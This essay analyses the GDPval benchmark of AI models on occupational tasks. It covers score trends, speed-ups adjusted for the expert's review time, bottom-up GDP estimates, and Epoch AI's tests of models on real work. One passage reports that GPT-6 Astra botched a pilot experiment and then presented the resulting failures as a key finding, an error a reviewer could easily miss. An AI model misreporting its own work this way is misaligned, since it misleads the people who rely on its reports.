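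Jack Clark made the most ambitious claim for GDPval, suggesting in Import AI that it could be to the broad economy what SWE-bench is to coding. SWE-bench gives models real bug reports from software projects and runs tests to check their fixes. Early models fixed very few of the bugs, but scores climbed quickly, and programming became one of the first professions to use AI heavily. Clark thought models were "extremely close to plugging in" to GDPval's 44 occupations as the equals of humans, and expected "extremely strange things" to happen to the economy as a result.

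One weakness of the comparison is that programmers can often check a model's work quickly by running tests, whereas someone has to read a care plan or a legal memo to check it. Clark recognised part of this problem in the same issue, writing that AI's economic effects depend on how capable models get and how fast they spread, and that nobody yet knows either. Clark thought AI was easy to deploy in software but was less sure about regulated industries and physical work. GDPval provides evidence about capability but almost none about how fast AI will be adopted.

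Import AI also quoted Julian Schrittwieser, another Anthropic researcher, whose post "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" criticised people who see AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never reach human level. Schrittwieser argued that, even on a fairly conservative extrapolation of the trends, 2026 would be "a pivotal year for the widespread integration of AI into the economy".

### How the 2025 forecasts held up

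The forecasts depended partly on how fast scores were rising. Patwardhan and colleagues called the rise roughly linear in the version posted on release day, so the term "super-linear" that Axios quoted may come from an earlier draft.

Scores then rose faster than a straight-line projection. OpenAI's best score went from 12.5% for GPT-4o in spring 2024 to 39.0% for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 1.8 percentage points a month. At that rate, an OpenAI model would have reached about 53% by the ICLR conference in April 2026, and a projection starting from Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would have reached about 62%. The top model on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster scored roughly 74%.

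That score is above parity with the human experts unless graders called nearly half of all comparisons ties. So Patwardhan was right to expect further progress, and a straight-line forecast from the 2025 scores would have been too low. The evidence for acceleration is weak, though, because it comes from a few models made by different companies. Developers may also have trained later models on similar tasks. The score can't keep accelerating for long because it can't exceed 100%.

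OpenAI was still using GDPval after that. Its economists measured how much GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, had improved on the benchmark in different kinds of work.

Schrittwieser's forecast was about the economy, where the record is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. "Widespread integration" was not yet a good description of American business, though most of the analysis was finished in June and so misses the second half of the year.

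### A hundred times faster and cheaper

The claim that models can do GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts is based only on comparing the model's running time and price with the expert's time and wages. Patwardhan and colleagues call this the naive ratio. For GPT-5 it was 90 for speed and 474 for cost, so "a hundred times cheaper" understates their figure. They had no cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

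The naive ratio ignores quality, so a model can do well on it by producing bad work quickly and cheaply. GPT-4o, for example, had the worst score of the four OpenAI models but was 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper than the experts.

In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens when an expert asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

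M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone.

For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, as calculated from the naive ratio. Review took 109 minutes on average, and the task took 404. With w at 39%, the expert has to redo the task 61% of the time, which adds an average of 246 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 saves 44 minutes. This makes the expert 1.12 times as fast, compared with the naive ratio of 90.

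Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. The table gives the speed-up for each approach, and a figure below 1 means using the model takes longer than working without it.

| Model | Score used for w | Naive speed-up | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
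| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's cost advantage shrinks in the same way, from 474 times to 1.18 times with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries. An advantage of 1.63 times means the work costs 39% less.

By the same formula, a model with GPT-5's running time saves the expert time only if w is above about 28%, because below that, reviewing takes more time than the successes save. This is why GPT-4o slows experts down and o4-mini barely helps. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, since reviewing each deliverable would still take 109 minutes. With a score of 74% and GPT-5's timings, the one-try speed-up would be about 1.85.

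Faster models would therefore save little time on GDPval's tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But even if GPT-5 had taken no time on GDPval, the expected time of 360 minutes would have fallen by less than five minutes.

Kan and colleagues write that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and this may be true of small jobs. But an average GDPval task costs $361 in human wages and $86 to review, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task. If GPT-5 had cost ten times as much, the one-try cost ratio would have fallen only from 1.18 to about 1.15.

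The calculation may underestimate the speed-up from using the model because it counts any loss to the human expert as a failure. Managers often accept work that is good enough, and experts rated most of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost as usable. If only about 18% of its deliverables are unusable, as the severity ratings suggest, the one-try speed-up rises to about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues add that people would get better at prompting and reviewing with practice, and that someone often has to review human work too.

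Other simplifications favour the model. The published ratios use averages across all tasks, but models fail more often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. Averaging is especially misleading when an expert retries the model until it succeeds. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 70% of the time on half the tasks and 8% on the other half. Its average is still 39%, which gives an expected time of 291 minutes under the published method. But the expert would need about 160 minutes for each easy task and over 1,400 for each hard one, an average of about 790. A sensible expert would give up sooner on the hard tasks, but would have to work out which ones they were. The calculation also leaves out catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

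### From tasks to the economy

The hosts of Justified Posteriors compared GDPval with *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. As they summarised it, Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on GDP from the top down by multiplying three numbers: how much work AI can do, how much labour it saves on that work, and how often using it is worthwhile. He finds that current AI would raise GDP by about 1%, or 0.1 percentage points a year if the change takes a decade. GDPval allows a bottom-up estimate, with a separate measurement for each of 220 tasks.

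The hosts roughly estimated that AI might be on course to automate $1 trillion of work a year, a third of the $3 trillion that workers in the 44 occupations earn. They called this about a twelfth of the economy, far above Acemoglu's 1%. But they got a twelfth by treating the 44 occupations as a quarter of the economy, when they had earlier described them as a quarter of labour income. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so $1 trillion is closer to 3%.

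The $3 trillion is also the value of the work that AI might do, whereas Acemoglu estimates the gain after paying for the labour that is still needed. GPT-5's one-try ratio of 1.18 means a cost reduction of about 15%. Applied to the full $3 trillion, that would save around $460 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, which is not far from Acemoglu's figure. This estimate is crude, because it overstates the savings by treating everything these people do as a GDPval task and understates them by ignoring other occupations and the better models released since. But it suggests that the two methods give closer results once the bottom-up estimate includes the cost of review.

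Completing a job's tasks is also not the same as doing the job. The hosts noticed that Claude appeared to beat human private detectives, and wondered whether detectives might be good at investigating but bad at making presentations. They also warned against reading too much into results for single occupations, which are based on very few tasks.

Seth Benzell gave the example of a bus company deciding when to replace an engine. A model could do the research and write the recommendation, but the company may want a person to hold responsible if the engine fails, and someone at a meeting may mention an unusual fact that changes the answer. Benzell asked whether a firm can separate the part that AI does well from the rest, in which case it may need fewer people. Otherwise, the same person will still go to the meeting but will bring a better report.

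Andrey Fradkin expected adoption to be slow because many people avoid useful tools. After reading the paper, Fradkin predicted that in late 2027 about 85% of the people who make digital documents for a living would still mainly make them themselves, rather than manage AI agents. Benzell predicted 95%. If Fradkin is right that adoption is almost unrelated to capability, GDPval could be an excellent measure of what models can do and still be of little use for predicting when firms will use them.

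### Evidence from outside the benchmark

OpenAI economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar tested part of this question in the company's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on December 2. They studied business users of ChatGPT around the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Total requests per active user grew only 1.4-fold, so much of the growth in requests to the most capable models came from people switching to them from weaker ones.

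Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests going to frontier models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance about 15% of the time with 19 departments.

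This is weak support for GDPval as a leading indicator. The true relationship could be stronger than it looks, because a few tasks per occupation give only a noisy measure of improvement. The authors concluded that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't account for everything that affects it. Their result is also about which model people choose at businesses that already pay for ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether an employee who switches to a stronger model is handing over a whole task or only asking for a better second opinion.

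In national data, Carollo and colleagues found that AI had small, somewhat mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on productivity. They attributed the recent rise in productivity growth to factors that predate generative AI. These findings don't refute OpenAI's argument that such data would lag, but OpenAI has never said how long the lag should be. If it could be a few years or several decades, almost any economic data would be compatible with GDPval being a leading indicator.

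Tests of complete projects fill some of the gap between benchmark tasks and national statistics. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects across 23 fields. When it launched in 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of them and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, according to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The commenter added that 45.6% of the failures fell below professional standards and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

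GPT-5 matched or beat experts in 38.8% of comparisons on GDPval, so measured performance depends heavily on the choice of work. The index is better evidence than GDPval about whether an agent could replace a freelancer on a whole project, but worse evidence about office jobs, where people rarely work to a freelance contract. The launch figures also come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

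Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed them all. In a larger test in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it sets for employees.

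Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the finished write-up could easily miss such an error.

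Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard either. This is compatible with a GDPval score above parity, since a model can beat a person's work on many self-contained tasks and still be unable to do an employee's tasks without help. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham made a similar distinction at Epoch in February. According to a summary reproduced by Longterm Wiki, they expected progress on such benchmarks to track economic usefulness but considered the tasks too self-contained to show full automation.

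Epoch's test is limited too, because it covers a handful of tasks at one research organisation, whose staff may be unusually demanding about charts and experiments. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that models can do makes the remaining set look further from automation than the original set.

The chart task is also the clearest case of automation in Epoch's results. As long as a model's charts needed correcting, a person still had to check and fix each one. Once most were acceptable on the first try, Epoch began to automate that step in its daily work. If other employers do the same, a steady rise in GDPval scores could have little effect on a task for years and then a large effect within months, and the average score would not show which task would be automated next.
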